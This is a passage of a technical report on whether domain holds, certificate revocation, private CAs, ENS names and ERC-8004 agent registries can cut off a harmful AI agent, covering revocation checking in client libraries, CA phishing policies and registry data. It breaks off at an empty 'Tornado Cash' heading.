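The 50 customers who use an agent registry can return once the registry lists the new address, and the 30 with a second endpoint can continue without a break. In the official MCP registry, the agent needs a new entry under org.example, since the operator can't update the old one during the hold. Any ratings or reviews attached to the old entry may not carry over to the new one.

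If the 120 customers with stored URLs returned at the rate of visitors to the first replacement booters, only 12 to 24 would come back. The real number would probably be higher, because a translation agent's customers have no reason to fear the police and the operator can email them. The operator can also sign the new card with its old key, so customers who stored that key can verify the card.

An agent that finds its own victims loses much less from a domain hold. The agent that sends false invoices, for instance, has no customers with its URL in their settings. If it needs a domain for its emails, its operator can buy another and use it in the next batch of emails. Spam filters may treat a newly registered domain as suspicious, but otherwise the operator loses about $135 and a few hours' work.

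Closing a service's payment account might do more damage than taking down its domain. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, the booters' revenue fell even though they began to accept Bitcoin. At vDOS, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite.

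## Revoking a certificate or refusing to renew it

If the translation agent moves to example.org, it needs a certificate for the new name, and a CA could refuse to issue one. A CA can also revoke the current certificate of an agent that hasn't moved. Neither measure affects the domain or the server, so the result depends on the clients. Most programs that call agents don't check for revocation unless their developers add the check.

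### How clients learn of a revocation

A certificate is a file on the agent's own server, so a CA can't delete or alter it. The CA has to publish the revocation somewhere else, and clients have to look there.

The older method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file with the serial numbers of certificates a CA has revoked. The CA/Browser Forum requires a CA to publish an updated list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. Mozilla's *CRLite* counts about 3,000 active CRLs with a total size of 300 MB, and a client would have to download them repeatedly to stay current.

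The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a client ask the CA, while connecting, whether a single certificate has been revoked. The answer is small, but the client has to wait for it, and the CA learns which site someone at a particular IP address is visiting. CAs' servers also failed to answer so often that most developers let the client connect when no answer arrives, a policy known as soft-fail. *Addressing Linux's Missing PKI Infrastructure* (2025) calls soft-fail checks largely ineffective. An attacker who can divert a client's traffic to a false server can often block the OCSP query too, and a soft-fail client will then connect even if the certificate has been revoked.

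Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only CRLs. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because a court could compel a CA to record who visits which site. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* warned that the change might affect some non-browser software.

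Browser makers now collect revocations centrally and send them to their users. Mozilla compresses all revocations of publicly logged certificates into a file, and each Firefox user downloads about 300 kB a day to keep it current. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and checks certificates against it locally. A CA may take 24 hours to publish a revocation, so Firefox could accept a revoked certificate for about a day and a half, plus the time Mozilla needs to process the lists.

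Google sends Chrome a much smaller, hand-picked list. Mozilla estimates that it covers about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1 per cent. An obscure agent's certificate would probably not be on it.

### What agent clients check

Browsers matter little here, because most clients of an A2A agent or a remote MCP server are programs that use the standard networking libraries of their language. The documentation for three common languages shows that none of them checks for revocation by default:

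| Language | Default | What a developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Python | The ssl module does not check CRLs | Download the right CRL, load it and turn on the check |
| Node.js | The client uses no CRL | Supply the CRL as a setting for the connection |
| Go | The documentation warns that the verification function does no revocation checking | Write or import a separate check |

A framework for building agents inherits these defaults unless its developers change them. Changing them takes considerable work, because each CA has its own revocation lists and the program has to keep them up to date. In Python, a connection fails if the developer turns on revocation checking but hasn't loaded a valid list, which gives developers a reason to leave it off.

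The problem is widest on Linux, where many agents run. According to Ochtman's *Upki*, programs other than browsers don't check revocation there at all, while Windows and macOS have system services for it. But even on Windows and macOS, Python and Node.js normally verify certificates with OpenSSL, a separate encryption library, instead of those services.

Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, is paying for a remedy called upki, which downloads Mozilla's compressed revocation data every two hours and lets other programs search it locally. *Try the upki preview for Ubuntu* (2026) demonstrates it with curl, a common command-line tool for web requests. With a modified version of OpenSSL, an unmodified curl refuses to connect to a test site with a revoked certificate.

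The developers aimed to include upki by default in Ubuntu 26.10, due in October 2026. Even then, only some agents would benefit. A Python program that uses Ubuntu's own OpenSSL should gain the check automatically. Node.js's official builds contain their own copy of OpenSSL, and Go doesn't use OpenSSL, so Node.js and Go programs would need further work. Many agents also run on other Linux distributions or older Ubuntu releases.

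No one appears to have published a measurement of how many agent clients check for revocation. Judging from the defaults, if a CA revoked the translation agent's certificate today, most customers' programs would probably keep connecting to the agent until the certificate expired. A customer who opened the agent's website in Firefox would see a warning within a day or two, but the same customer's Python program would still connect.

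### Refusing to renew

Python, Node.js and Go check a certificate's expiry date by default. If a CA refuses to renew a certificate, clients that never check a revocation list will therefore still reject it, but only after it expires.

The CA/Browser Forum used this difference to argue for shorter certificate lifetimes. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which set the current schedule, describes revocation services as unreliable and expiry dates as very reliable. Twenty-five CAs voted for the ballot and five abstained. All four software suppliers that voted, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, supported it. *47-Day TLS Certificates*, updated on 9 November 2026, shows no change to the remaining reductions.

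How long an agent can continue after a refusal depends on when its operator last renewed. Operators usually renew well before the expiry date, and AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* assumes renewal after two thirds of the lifetime. Let *L* be the lifetime in days. If the CA decides at a random moment to stop issuing to the operator, the current certificate is equally likely to be any age from 0 to 2*L*/3. The time left is *L* minus that age, so it lies between *L*/3 and *L*, and the average is

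(*L*/3 + *L*)/2 = 2*L*/3

| Lifetime in days | Shortest time left | Average time left | Longest time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (current maximum) | 67 | 133 | 200 |
| 100 (maximum from March 2027) | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| 90 (standard at Let's Encrypt) | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 47 (maximum from March 2029) | 16 | 31 | 47 |
| 6 (short-lived) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Refusing to renew the longest certificates is far too slow for an emergency. An agent that sends false invoices could continue for another four months on average before its certificate expired, and it might not need the certificate to send them. With six-day certificates, refusal takes effect in about four days, not much longer than the two days a domain hold may need to reach every resolver.

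Let's Encrypt began offering six-day certificates to everyone in January 2026. The CA/Browser Forum treats a certificate valid for up to seven days as short-lived and doesn't require CAs to revoke it, because it will soon expire. Short-lived certificates are optional, though, and an operator who expects trouble with a CA can choose the longest-lasting certificate available.

*Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) calls for the revocation of an agent's certificate to take effect in milliseconds. Short-lived public certificates last far longer than that, but their expiry limits how long a revoked certificate can be used, even if the client doesn't check a revocation list.

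If a CA refuses to renew a certificate or revokes it, an operator who can still prove control of the domain can go to another CA, since clients usually trust dozens. An operator with automated software could have a replacement in minutes, and after a refusal that would be long before the old certificate expired. An agent at a working domain would be unable to get a certificate only if every CA its clients trust refused to issue one.

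### When the domain is suspended too

A domain hold removes this option, because the operator can't pass a new test of domain control at any CA. The agent's certificate therefore eventually expires for all clients, including those that don't check for revocation.

After a domain is suspended, its operator may have a valid certificate for longer than the current one's remaining life, because a CA may rely on an earlier test to renew it. If the CA may reuse a test for *V* days and issues certificates for *L* days, the operator could renew on the last permitted day and have a valid certificate until *V* + *L* days after the test. The current limits allow 200 + 200 = 400 days, although the next reduction will shorten this for a domain suspended in late 2026. The total falls to 200 days under the March 2027 limits and 57 days under the March 2029 limits. CAs can also set stricter limits. Let's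 Encrypt has reused tests for 30 days, which allows at most 120 days with its standard certificates.

Shortly before it issues a certificate, the CA must still check the domain's DNS for a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record, where the domain's controller can list the CAs allowed to issue for it. But a domain on hold disappears from the DNS, so it has no such record, and a CA that finds none may issue. A hold therefore doesn't stop a renewal based on an old test.

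The delay matters only to clients that have kept the agent's IP address and can still connect during the hold. Once the certificate expires, they get an error unless someone turns verification off.

After a seizure, the new holder can publish a CAA record that names only the CA it uses, so that other CAs must refuse to issue the former operator a certificate for the domain. If both use the same CA, the record can also specify the new holder's account there, and from 15 March 2027 every CA has to respect that restriction. The new holder can then ask the CA to revoke the old certificate, which the former operator's server may still be using. Clients that don't check for revocation will accept that certificate until it expires, but only if they connect to that server.

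### When a CA has to revoke

The CA/Browser Forum sets two deadlines, which don't apply to short-lived certificates. A CA must revoke within 24 hours if, among other things:

- the certificate's holder asks it to, or never authorised the certificate;
- someone else has obtained the private key or can easily calculate it;
- the CA's test of control over the name turns out to be unreliable.

It should revoke within 24 hours, and must within five days, if:

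- it obtains evidence that someone misused the certificate;
- the holder broke an important term of its agreement with the CA;
- the holder may no longer legally use the name, for instance after a court decision;
- someone used a wildcard certificate for a fraudulent subdomain.

Most of these grounds concern keys, names and paperwork. None mentions phishing, malware or harmful agents, so a complaint about an agent's conduct usually depends on the grounds that use the words "misused" and "agreement". A phishing site uses its certificate for the normal purpose of proving control of a name and encrypting a connection. One CA could reasonably decide that this is not misuse, and another that any use in a fraud is misuse. A CA can remove the doubt by banning fraud in its customer agreement.

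The CA/Browser Forum expects CAs to consider a certificate holder's conduct. Anyone can report a problem, and the CA has 24 hours to investigate and give a preliminary answer to both the complainant and the holder. When it sets a date for revocation, it should weigh the harm, the effect on users and the source of the complaint. A police report of illegal activity should count for more than a shopper's complaint about goods that never arrived. But this is only advice on weighing complaints, and a CA that finds no ground for revocation has no duty to act.

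A court can also delay a revocation. In July 2024, DigiCert, a large commercial CA, found a fault in its domain checks and had to revoke tens of thousands of certificates within 24 hours. One customer, Alegeus, obtained a court order that temporarily stopped DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. According to the public discussion in Mozilla's *DigiCert*, the judge granted the order less than four hours before the deadline. An operator who thinks a revocation is unjustified could seek a similar order, if a court will act in time.

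### How CAs responded to phishing reports

*Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2021) tested how CAs respond to reports of fraudulent sites. In 2019 the researchers obtained 20 certificates, two from each of seven CAs and three resellers, and set up a fake bank-style login page for each. They used random domain names and paths so that real users would be unlikely to find the pages, and the forms didn't collect passwords. They reported one page of each pair to the company that supplied its certificate and the other only to Google Safe Browsing, which browsers use to warn people about dangerous sites.

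| Company | First response to the direct report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RapidSSL, GeoTrust and their two resellers (DigiCert group) | 1 to 5 hours | Revocation in about a day |
| GlobalSign | Within an hour | Revocation after 17 days |
| Comodo (now Sectigo), its reseller and cPanel | 16 hours to 3.5 days | No revocation after 11 months |
| Let's Encrypt | About an hour | No revocation, on grounds of policy |
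| GoDaddy | None | No revocation after 11 months |

GlobalSign first told the researchers that the site had broken no rules. After other people complained, it changed its mind and revoked both certificates. It was the only CA to revoke a certificate that the researchers had reported only to Google.

In a second test, the researchers registered pyp-al.com, a domain that criminals had used in a real phishing attack and that Google had put on its blocklist, and requested new certificates for it. None of the CAs made the extra checks that the researchers expected for such a name. RapidSSL and GeoTrust also failed to block requests that contained the public keys of certificates they had just revoked for phishing.

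The sample is small, with one direct report to each company, and the CAs may have changed their procedures since. But chance alone doesn't explain such large differences, because Let's Encrypt's refusal was a stated policy. An operator who loses a certificate at a strict CA could apply to a more lenient one.

Anyone with the link could see these fake login pages. Investigators at a CA, like those at a registrar, would probably find an agent harder to check.

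### Whether CAs should judge content

Let's Encrypt set out its reasons before it opened to the public. Aas (2015) argues in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that a CA sees too little of a site to judge it. Companies such as Google and Microsoft examine huge numbers of pages, while a CA checks who controls a name and doesn't see what happens there afterwards. A site's content can also change much faster than a CA can issue or revoke certificates, and an otherwise honest site may have a single bad page.

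Aas adds that strict CAs achieve little while criminals can go to lenient ones. Finally, he argues that almost every site now needs encryption, which used to be an extra for banks and shops. A CA that refuses a certificate can therefore keep someone off the web, and its mistakes amount to censorship.

Let's Encrypt nevertheless at first checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, because many people were uneasy about dropping all such checks. It stopped doing so in January 2019.

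The SSL Store's *A Call To Let's Encrypt* presents the opposing view. It reports that all major CAs before Let's Encrypt believed they should refuse or revoke certificates for malicious sites. The SSL Store resells certificates from commercial CAs, so it competes with Let's Encrypt, which is free. It counted 988 Let's Encrypt certificates with "PayPal" in the name, only four of which appeared to have a harmless use. The SSL Store accepted that Let's Encrypt would not police content in general and asked it to block only this word, which would have affected almost no harmless sites.

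The security firm Netcraft criticised the timing of the Google check. An automated CA usually issues the certificate before the criminal uploads the phishing page, so Google's list can't contain the site yet. In *Let's Encrypt and Comodo issue thousands of certificates for phishing*, Netcraft argued that CAs should reconsider their policy where they can foresee misuse and prevent it automatically, for example when a name imitates Apple's or Dropbox's login page.

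The two sides are partly talking about different cases. Aas's point about limited visibility doesn't apply to deceptive names, because a CA can recognise those without looking at the site. It does apply to an agent at example.com that sends false invoices, since the CA couldn't detect the fraud from the name.

One part of Let's Encrypt's case is weaker for agents. Aas could point to browsers as a better place to stop phishing because they warn people about pages on Google's list. A Python program that calls an agent doesn't normally check that list, so it may have no such protection. But the program usually ignores revocation too, so a CA that decided to police agents would have little immediate effect on such clients. The CA would have to rely on refusing renewals, and another CA could undo that by issuing a certificate. For now, a complaint to the registrar or hosting company is likely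 to achieve more.

### Sanctioned Russian sites

CAs withdrew certificates for political reasons after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Thawte, a DigiCert brand, revoked certificates for the websites of Russia's central bank and the banks VTB and Promsvyazbank, which were under Western sanctions. DigiCert also stopped issuing certificates to customers in Russia and Belarus. The banks kept their .ru domains, which a Russian registry controls, so the sites remained in the DNS.

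After the withdrawals, most Russian site operators could still replace their certificates, because other CAs, including GlobalSign and Let's Encrypt, continued to serve many Russian customers. Sanctioned banks had fewer choices, since a CA may break the law by dealing with them.

In March 2022, Russia's digital ministry began offering free certificates from a national CA to Russian organisations whose foreign certificates had expired or otherwise become invalid. Chrome, Firefox and Safari didn't include the CA's root certificate, so visitors saw a warning unless they installed it themselves or used a browser that accepted it, such as Yandex's. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, started moving its sites to the national certificates that September and told customers to install the root certificate or use a browser that accepted it.

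A government could therefore replace the missing CA quickly, but it couldn't make foreign software trust the replacement. If a Russian agent used a certificate from the national CA, a Russian company could add the CA's root certificate to its own programs and use the agent, but a client in another country would reject the connection by default. Many of those foreign clients' operators were already unlikely customers because of sanctions.

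People who install a new root also take a risk, because its operator can issue a certificate for any name, including a foreign bank or email service, and use it to read traffic that passes through a network the operator controls. Yandex limited this risk by accepting the national certificates only for sites on a published list. A developer can also limit it by having a program trust the root only when connecting to one agent.

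The case is weak evidence about harmful agents in general, because few operators have a state willing to run a CA for them. But it shows that CAs can act together when sanctions law puts pressure on all of them, and that even then, customers who weren't sanctioned themselves still had some alternatives.

### Private CAs and mutual TLS

In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate. Mutual TLS requires one from the client as well, so that a service knows which agent is calling. A2A includes it among the login methods an agent card can list. The connection works as follows:

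1. The agent connects to the service and checks the service's certificate.
2. The service asks for the agent's certificate.
3. The agent sends it and signs part of the exchange with its private key.
4. The service checks the signature, the expiry date and the issuer, then decides what this agent may do.

Companies usually issue their agents' certificates from a private CA, whose root they install on their own machines. Suppose a bank runs 40 agents this way, and one begins to make wrong payments. The bank can delete that agent from the payment service's list of permitted callers, and the service will reject its next connection. It can also revoke the agent's certificate and make every internal service check the revocation list. Revocation works far better here than on the public web, because the bank controls the CA and all the software that has to enforce the revocation.

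The bank can also stop renewing the certificate. Private certificates can be very short-lived. SPIRE, open-source software that issues certificates to programs, makes them valid for one hour by default. If the agent renews after two thirds of that time, its current certificate will expire 20 to 60 minutes after the bank stops renewals, or 40 minutes on average, even if a service never checks for revocation.

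TLS checks certificates at the start of a connection, so the bank also has to close any connections the agent already has open. The agent may still be able to reach outside services that use other logins.

Two companies can connect their agents by each accepting the other's private root certificate. Either company can later end the connection by removing the other's root, without asking a registrar, a public CA or the other company. This cuts off all of the other company's agents, so a company that wants to block just one has to reject that agent's certificate or name.

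Some companies used public certificates for this purpose instead. A certificate lists its permitted uses, and public CAs long included both server and client authentication. Google now requires the CAs that Chrome trusts to issue public certificates for servers only, and CAs are phasing out client authentication. Let's Encrypt removed it from its standard certificates in February 2026. A company whose partners' agents identify themselves with public certificates has to move those agents to a private CA or another kind of login. Agent Name Service certificates, which come from that scheme's own CA, are one possible replacement.

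The change moves power over calling agents from public CAs to whoever runs the private ones. That suits a company that wants to control its own agents. It does little to help outsiders stop a harmful agent whose operator also runs the CA, because that operator won't revoke its own certificate. The service receiving the agent's calls has to refuse them itself.

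## Blockchain names and on-chain agent registries

Registrars, registries and CAs can act against the translation agent because they keep or sign records that its clients need. Two newer systems put some of these records on a blockchain, a database that many independent computers copy and that accepts a change only if it has a valid signature and follows shared rules. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) keeps names, and ERC-8004 keeps a directory of AI agents, in contracts on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain. Contracts are small programs that hold data and change it only as their code allows. A registrar can't put either kind of entry on hold, but clients have to reach the blockchain to read an entry, and the entry often contains an ordinary web address.

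### An ENS lookup

Suppose the operator also holds the ENS name example.eth and uses translate.example.eth for the agent. A client that supports ENS looks up the name in four steps:

1. It converts the name into a fixed-length number, the namehash.
2. It sends the namehash to the ENS registry contract, which returns the address of another contract, called the resolver contract. If there is none for this name, the client tries the one for example.eth, which may answer for all the names beneath it.
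3. It asks the resolver contract for a particular record.
4. The resolver contract returns the record.

The namehash N depends on every part of the name. If H is Ethereum's hash function and ‖ joins two values, then

N(empty name) = 32 zero bytes

N(*label*.*rest*) = H( N(*rest*) ‖ H(*label*) )

The client calculates the value for eth first, then for example.eth, then for the whole name. A resolver contract holds the records, so it is more like a DNS host than a DNS resolver. Ethereum adds a block of changes every 12 seconds, so a client that looks up the name a minute after a change normally gets the new record.

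A record may be a cryptocurrency address, a pointer to a website on a peer-to-peer storage network, or free text. An agent's operator would probably use a text record with a URL, such as https://translate.example.com/a2a/v1. The client then looks up translate.example.com in DNS, and a hold on example.com makes that lookup fail.

The operator can't avoid this by writing https://translate.example.eth instead. The DNS root has no .eth, and ICANN is unlikely to add it because ETH is the three-letter country code for Ethiopia. Public CAs also aren't allowed to issue certificates for names outside the DNS root, so an ordinary client could neither find the server nor verify it. Even so, the sample file in an early draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* lists an MCP server at https://mcp.agent.eth/, which a client would need special software to reach.

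### Who can change or remove a .eth name

The operator rents example.eth from a registrar contract for a yearly fee. If the operator stops paying, the name expires, and after a 90-day grace period anyone can register it. The price starts very high and falls over three weeks, but a stranger could eventually register the name and receive requests from the agent's clients, as with a lapsed .com domain.

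While the registration lasts, control depends on a private key:

| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever has the operator's key | Change every record or transfer the name | – |
| The holder of example.eth | Replace or delete translate.example.eth, even if someone else uses it, unless the holder has given up that right | Change example.eth after losing the key |
| The ENS DAO, whose members vote on ENS policy | Change prices and the rules for new registrations | Take a registered .eth name from its holder |
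| ENS Labs, which develops the software | Change its own website and tools | Edit or delete a name |
| A court | Order a person or company to use a key it holds | Make the contracts change a record without the key |

A court order is therefore useful only against someone the court can identify and reach. If the operator is anonymous, there is no company like Verisign that can replace the records. But if a platform keeps the key for the operator or gives agents names under its own .eth name, it can remove a single agent, much as a hosting platform can with names under its DNS domain.

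Victims of theft are also worse off with .eth names, because nobody can return a name after a thief has transferred it to another key. Namecheap, by contrast, could return Across's hijacked domain.

These rules apply to the original ENS contracts. ENS Labs has been preparing a second version, ENSv2, and in February 2026 dropped its plan to build a separate network for it and chose Ethereum instead. A separate network would have added another operator that might delay or stop changes. ENSv2 gives each name its own registry contract for the names beneath it, so holders can set different rules. Finding out who can delete an agent's name will therefore require reading the rules for that name.

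ENS also accepts ordinary domain names, but these remain tied to the DNS. The holder of example.com can use DNSSEC to prove control of the name and set it up in ENS. The ENS entry survives a hold if the holder has recorded the proof on the blockchain, but not if clients fetch the DNS records at each lookup. After a seizure, the new holder can make its own proof and take over the ENS entry.

### Getting to the blockchain

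A client can read Ethereum directly only if its operator runs a node, a computer that tracks the whole blockchain and needs a lot of storage. Most developers instead use an access provider such as Infura or Alchemy. The client sends its request to the provider's https address, so an ENS lookup usually begins with a DNS lookup and a certificate check for a domain that the agent's operator doesn't own.

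An access provider can refuse requests that involve a particular contract, customer or country. In March 2022, Infura cut off users in Venezuela by mistake while applying new sanctions rules. A provider can also give a false answer. Software called a light client detects false answers by checking them against data that Ethereum's validators have signed, but it doesn't help if the provider gives no answer.

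The client's developer can usually switch to another provider, because all of them should have the same data. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, read thousands of agent entries through Alchemy and notes that any provider with the full history would return identical results. But the client may have only one provider in its settings, and if that provider stops serving it, its lookups fail until someone adds another.

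Some ENS names also depend on a web server. Their resolver contract gives the client a list of https addresses where it can get the record, instead of storing the record itself. The client fetches the record and passes it back to the contract, which checks it. Names under base.eth, which belong to Coinbase's Base network, have worked this way. The check can catch a forged record, but the lookup fails if the server's operator withholds the record or loses the server's domain.

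People whose browsers don't support ENS can use a gateway, an ordinary web service that does the lookup for them. For example, adding .limo to a .eth name takes the visitor to eth.limo, which finds the name's record and returns the website from peer-to-peer storage. The gateway's operator can block a single name, and a registrar can disable the whole gateway by suspending its domain. The hijacking of eth.limo's domain in April 2026 put every site behind the gateway at risk, although the ENS records hadn't changed. In 2022, the domain of an older gateway, eth.link, expired while the person who could renew it was in prison. Another company bought it, and ENS's developers needed a court order to get it back.

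These gateways mainly serve fixed files, so they could deliver the translation agent's card but couldn't translate a document. To use the agent, a client still has to connect to the endpoint.

The last requirement is client software that supports ENS. Neither A2A nor MCP requires ENS support, and the networking libraries that most agents use pass translate.example.eth to the DNS, which replies that the name doesn't exist. A developer can add ENS support with a library, but a client without it can't use the .eth name.

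### How ERC-8004 identifies an agent

ERC-8004 registers agents in a shared directory instead of giving them readable names. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and has spread to other blockchains, although *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) still listed it as a draft in October.

Each blockchain has its own Identity Registry, a contract that gives every new agent a number and a token. The agent's full identifier consists of the blockchain, the contract's address and the number. Whoever holds the token owns the entry and can transfer it or let others manage it. According to Quicknode (2026), an access provider, the contract has the same address on every supported blockchain, so clients don't need separate settings to find it.

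An entry contains little besides an agentURI, the address of a registration file. The file describes the agent and lists its services, such as an A2A card, an MCP server or an ENS name. It can be in any of three kinds of place:

- On a web server, in which case the agentURI is an https address and clients need the domain to get the file.
- On IPFS, a peer-to-peer storage network where the address is derived from a hash of the file. Clients can get the file from any machine that has a copy, but at least one has to keep it online.
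- In the agentURI itself, as encoded text. This is called a data URI, and anyone who can read the entry has the file.

The owner can change the agentURI at any time by calling the setAgentURI function. The agent's number stays the same, and the blockchain keeps a record of every earlier agentURI.

Some operators do not own their agents' registry entries. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that shared contracts from two platforms, Olas and UniAgent, held 605 and 1,243 agent tokens respectively. An operator whose token is in a platform's contract may depend on the platform's rules to update the entry. Another platform, Nookplot, had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens to separate addresses, whose holders could then update the entries themselves.

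### Whether the entry and the domain belong together

The registry contract can't check who owns a domain. In *ERC-8004*, a forum discussion of an early draft, a participant pointed out that a stranger could register an agent under someone else's domain before the real owner did. The drafters left it to clients to check ownership.

Pinata, which stores files for blockchain projects, describes an optional check for false registry entries. The agent's operator publishes a file called agent-registration.json in the /.well-known/ directory of the endpoint's domain, and the file names the matching entry. If someone registered a false entry for translate.example.com, a client that ran the check would find no matching file. A hold on example.com makes the check impossible. After a seizure, the new holder can delete the file or publish one that names a different entry.

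ENS has a similar standard that doesn't need the DNS. If an agent's entry claims translate.example.eth, the client looks for a text record under that name whose label contains the registry's address and the agent's number. Any non-empty value confirms the link, and verification fails if the record is missing. The ENS name's holder can therefore remove the link by deleting the record. If a thief stole the agent's token but not the ENS name, the operator could do this, and clients that check the record would no longer accept the entry as belonging to that name.

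Like a certificate, neither check is evidence of honesty, and Sun and colleagues add that registration doesn't show whether an agent can do the work it offers.

### How permanent an entry is

Quicknode describes a registered agent's record as permanent, and the ERC-8004 draft states that nobody can delete on-chain pointers. The blockchain's history does keep the pointers, but the contract may not return them to a client today, because someone may be able to replace its code.

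The source code that Mantlescan shows at the registry's address on Mantle, another blockchain, includes an upgradeable proxy. Clients call the proxy, which stores the data and passes each call to a second contract that contains the rules. Replacing the second contract can change the rules without changing the address. According to *UPGRADEABLE IMPLEMENTATION*, a developer's note in a copy of the project's code, only the contract's owner may authorise a replacement.

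If the live registries work as that note describes, their owner could upgrade them to add a function that hides or freezes an agent's entry. This would give the owner a power similar to a domain registry's, and a court could try to use it. However, the note is a weak source, and there is no sign that anyone has used an upgrade against an agent. Anyone could see such a change on the blockchain, and a developer could still read the old values from the blockchain's history.

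### What the entries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, then fetched the file each one pointed to.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No agentURI | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| File inside the entry (data URI) | About 29% | 81% | About 29% |
| Valid file with at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
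| agentURI changed after registration | 1.4% | 0.8% | 14.9% |
| Any upkeep more than a day after registration | 0.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

The fourth row covers roughly 12,000 agents, or 7 per cent of the total. Xiong and colleagues call these service endpoints "live" in their abstract, but in the body they count services that the file declares. A file can declare an endpoint that no longer works, so fewer agents would probably answer a request.

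Most entries on BNB Smart Chain contain their whole file in a data URI, so the file survives a hold. But hardly any of these files list a service, so most of them describe an agent that clients have no way to contact. One description, of a trading agent, accounts for 49,187 entries, nearly all of them on that blockchain.

Most of the declared endpoints probably depend on the DNS, because web pages, MCP and A2A services all normally use https addresses. Web pages make up nearly 70 per cent of the declarations on BNB Smart Chain, and MCP and A2A make up almost half on Base. The study's appendices don't break the endpoints down by hostname, so they don't show how many are at ordinary domains.

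Liu looked more closely at the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, which their owners registered in less than eight hours. About ten weeks later, 2,144 of them had an agentURI, and 1,990 of those were https addresses. Only 72 led to a usable file. Many of the others returned a web page or an error message, and some didn't respond.

Many of the 2,000 files may never have existed, so this doesn't prove that 2,000 had disappeared. But two of the 72 files were gone when Liu went back to archive them, while their entries remained on the blockchain. Of the 72, three were data URIs, ten were on IPFS, and the other 59 (82 per cent) were on web servers, where a hold could have made them unavailable.

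*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger count of 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. Of these, 238,206 were on BNB Smart Chain. Across all 26 blockchains, 20,922 identities (5.4 per cent) listed an MCP service.

The two totals aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that registrations more than doubled in under three months. Jin and colleagues covered more blockchains and took their totals from a public registry interface, whereas Xiong and colleagues read the contracts' own records. On two blockchains that both teams covered, the August count is lower than the earlier one, with 29,172 agents on Ethereum and 40,591 on Base. Entries don't normally disappear, so the two methods must count different things.

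Search services also have some power over discovery. A client that needs a translator won't read hundreds of thousands of entries itself. It will use a service that has already collected them, and that service can leave out an agent whose entry is still on the blockchain.

### A hold on example.com

Suppose the translation agent has an ERC-8004 entry and an ENS name, and Verisign puts example.com on hold. The operator moves the agent to example.org and updates both. What happens to a client depends on where it starts:

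| The client starts from | During the hold | After the operator's update |
|---|---|---|
| A stored URL at translate.example.com | It can't connect | It still can't connect until someone changes the URL |
| The ERC-8004 entry, with the file at translate.example.com | It finds the entry but can't get the file | It gets the new file and connects |
| The ERC-8004 entry, with the file inside it | It gets the file but can't connect | It gets the new file and connects |
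| translate.example.eth | It gets the old URL and can't connect | It gets the new URL and connects |

The permanent entry keeps the agent listed during the hold but doesn't keep it reachable, because the entry doesn't protect the endpoint. The entry helps the operator mainly after the move, when clients can find the new endpoint under an identity they already know.

If the 50 customers who look the agent up before each task did so through ERC-8004, they could return within about a minute of the update. The operator could keep the old entry and its ratings, unlike in the official MCP registry.

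Few owners seem to use this ability. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, almost no entries on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain showed any upkeep more than a day after registration, and on Base only 3.1 per cent did. These figures don't include changes to files on web servers, which an owner can edit without using the blockchain. They also come from the first months of a new system, when few agents had a reason to move.

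A harmful agent's operator can make the same update. Someone then has to get the new domain suspended too, and the operator may move again. If each hold takes *R* hours from the day the new address appears, and each move takes *M* hours, the share of the time that the agent is reachable is

*R* / (*R* + *M*)

If the registrar takes two business days to act, as in ICANN's phishing example, and the operator takes two hours to move, the formula gives 48/50, or 96 per cent. If the registrar acts in nine and a half hours, as Name.com did, the result is 83 per cent. If the registrar takes 48 hours but the operator needs 19 hours to return, like the median booter in December 2022, it is 72 per cent. The formula assumes that clients read the entry before every task and that the operator always has another domain and a working server.

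Every change of agentURI is public, so investigators can see it as soon as clients can and complain to the new domain's registrar the same day. They lack this advantage with a private Telegram channel.

Some malware looks up its control server's address on a blockchain, where no registrar can remove it. Defenders can still block an infected computer's connections to the control server and to the services it uses to read the blockchain.

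### Bad ratings as a lever

Someone who can't remove an agent's entry might try to keep clients away by giving the agent bad ratings. ERC-8004 has a Reputation Registry where anyone except the agent's owner and managers can leave feedback. Xiong and colleagues found that leaving feedback costs a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

The contract accepts almost any number as a score, so a single entry can outweigh all the others. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of

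(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

changes the average to any target *t*. Suppose the translation agent has 200 ratings with an average of 95 out of 100. A single rating of −19,000 brings the average down to zero.

A client can protect itself by counting only feedback from reviewers it trusts, as the standard recommends. But Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base as probable fakes working together. Without those reviewers' feedback, 86.8 per cent of the rated agents on Base had no valid ratings left.

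This makes ratings a poor way to warn people about the agent that sends false invoices. Its operator could offset many complaints by spending a few cents on positive ratings, and a competitor could ruin an honest agent's score for as little.

### Tornado Cash

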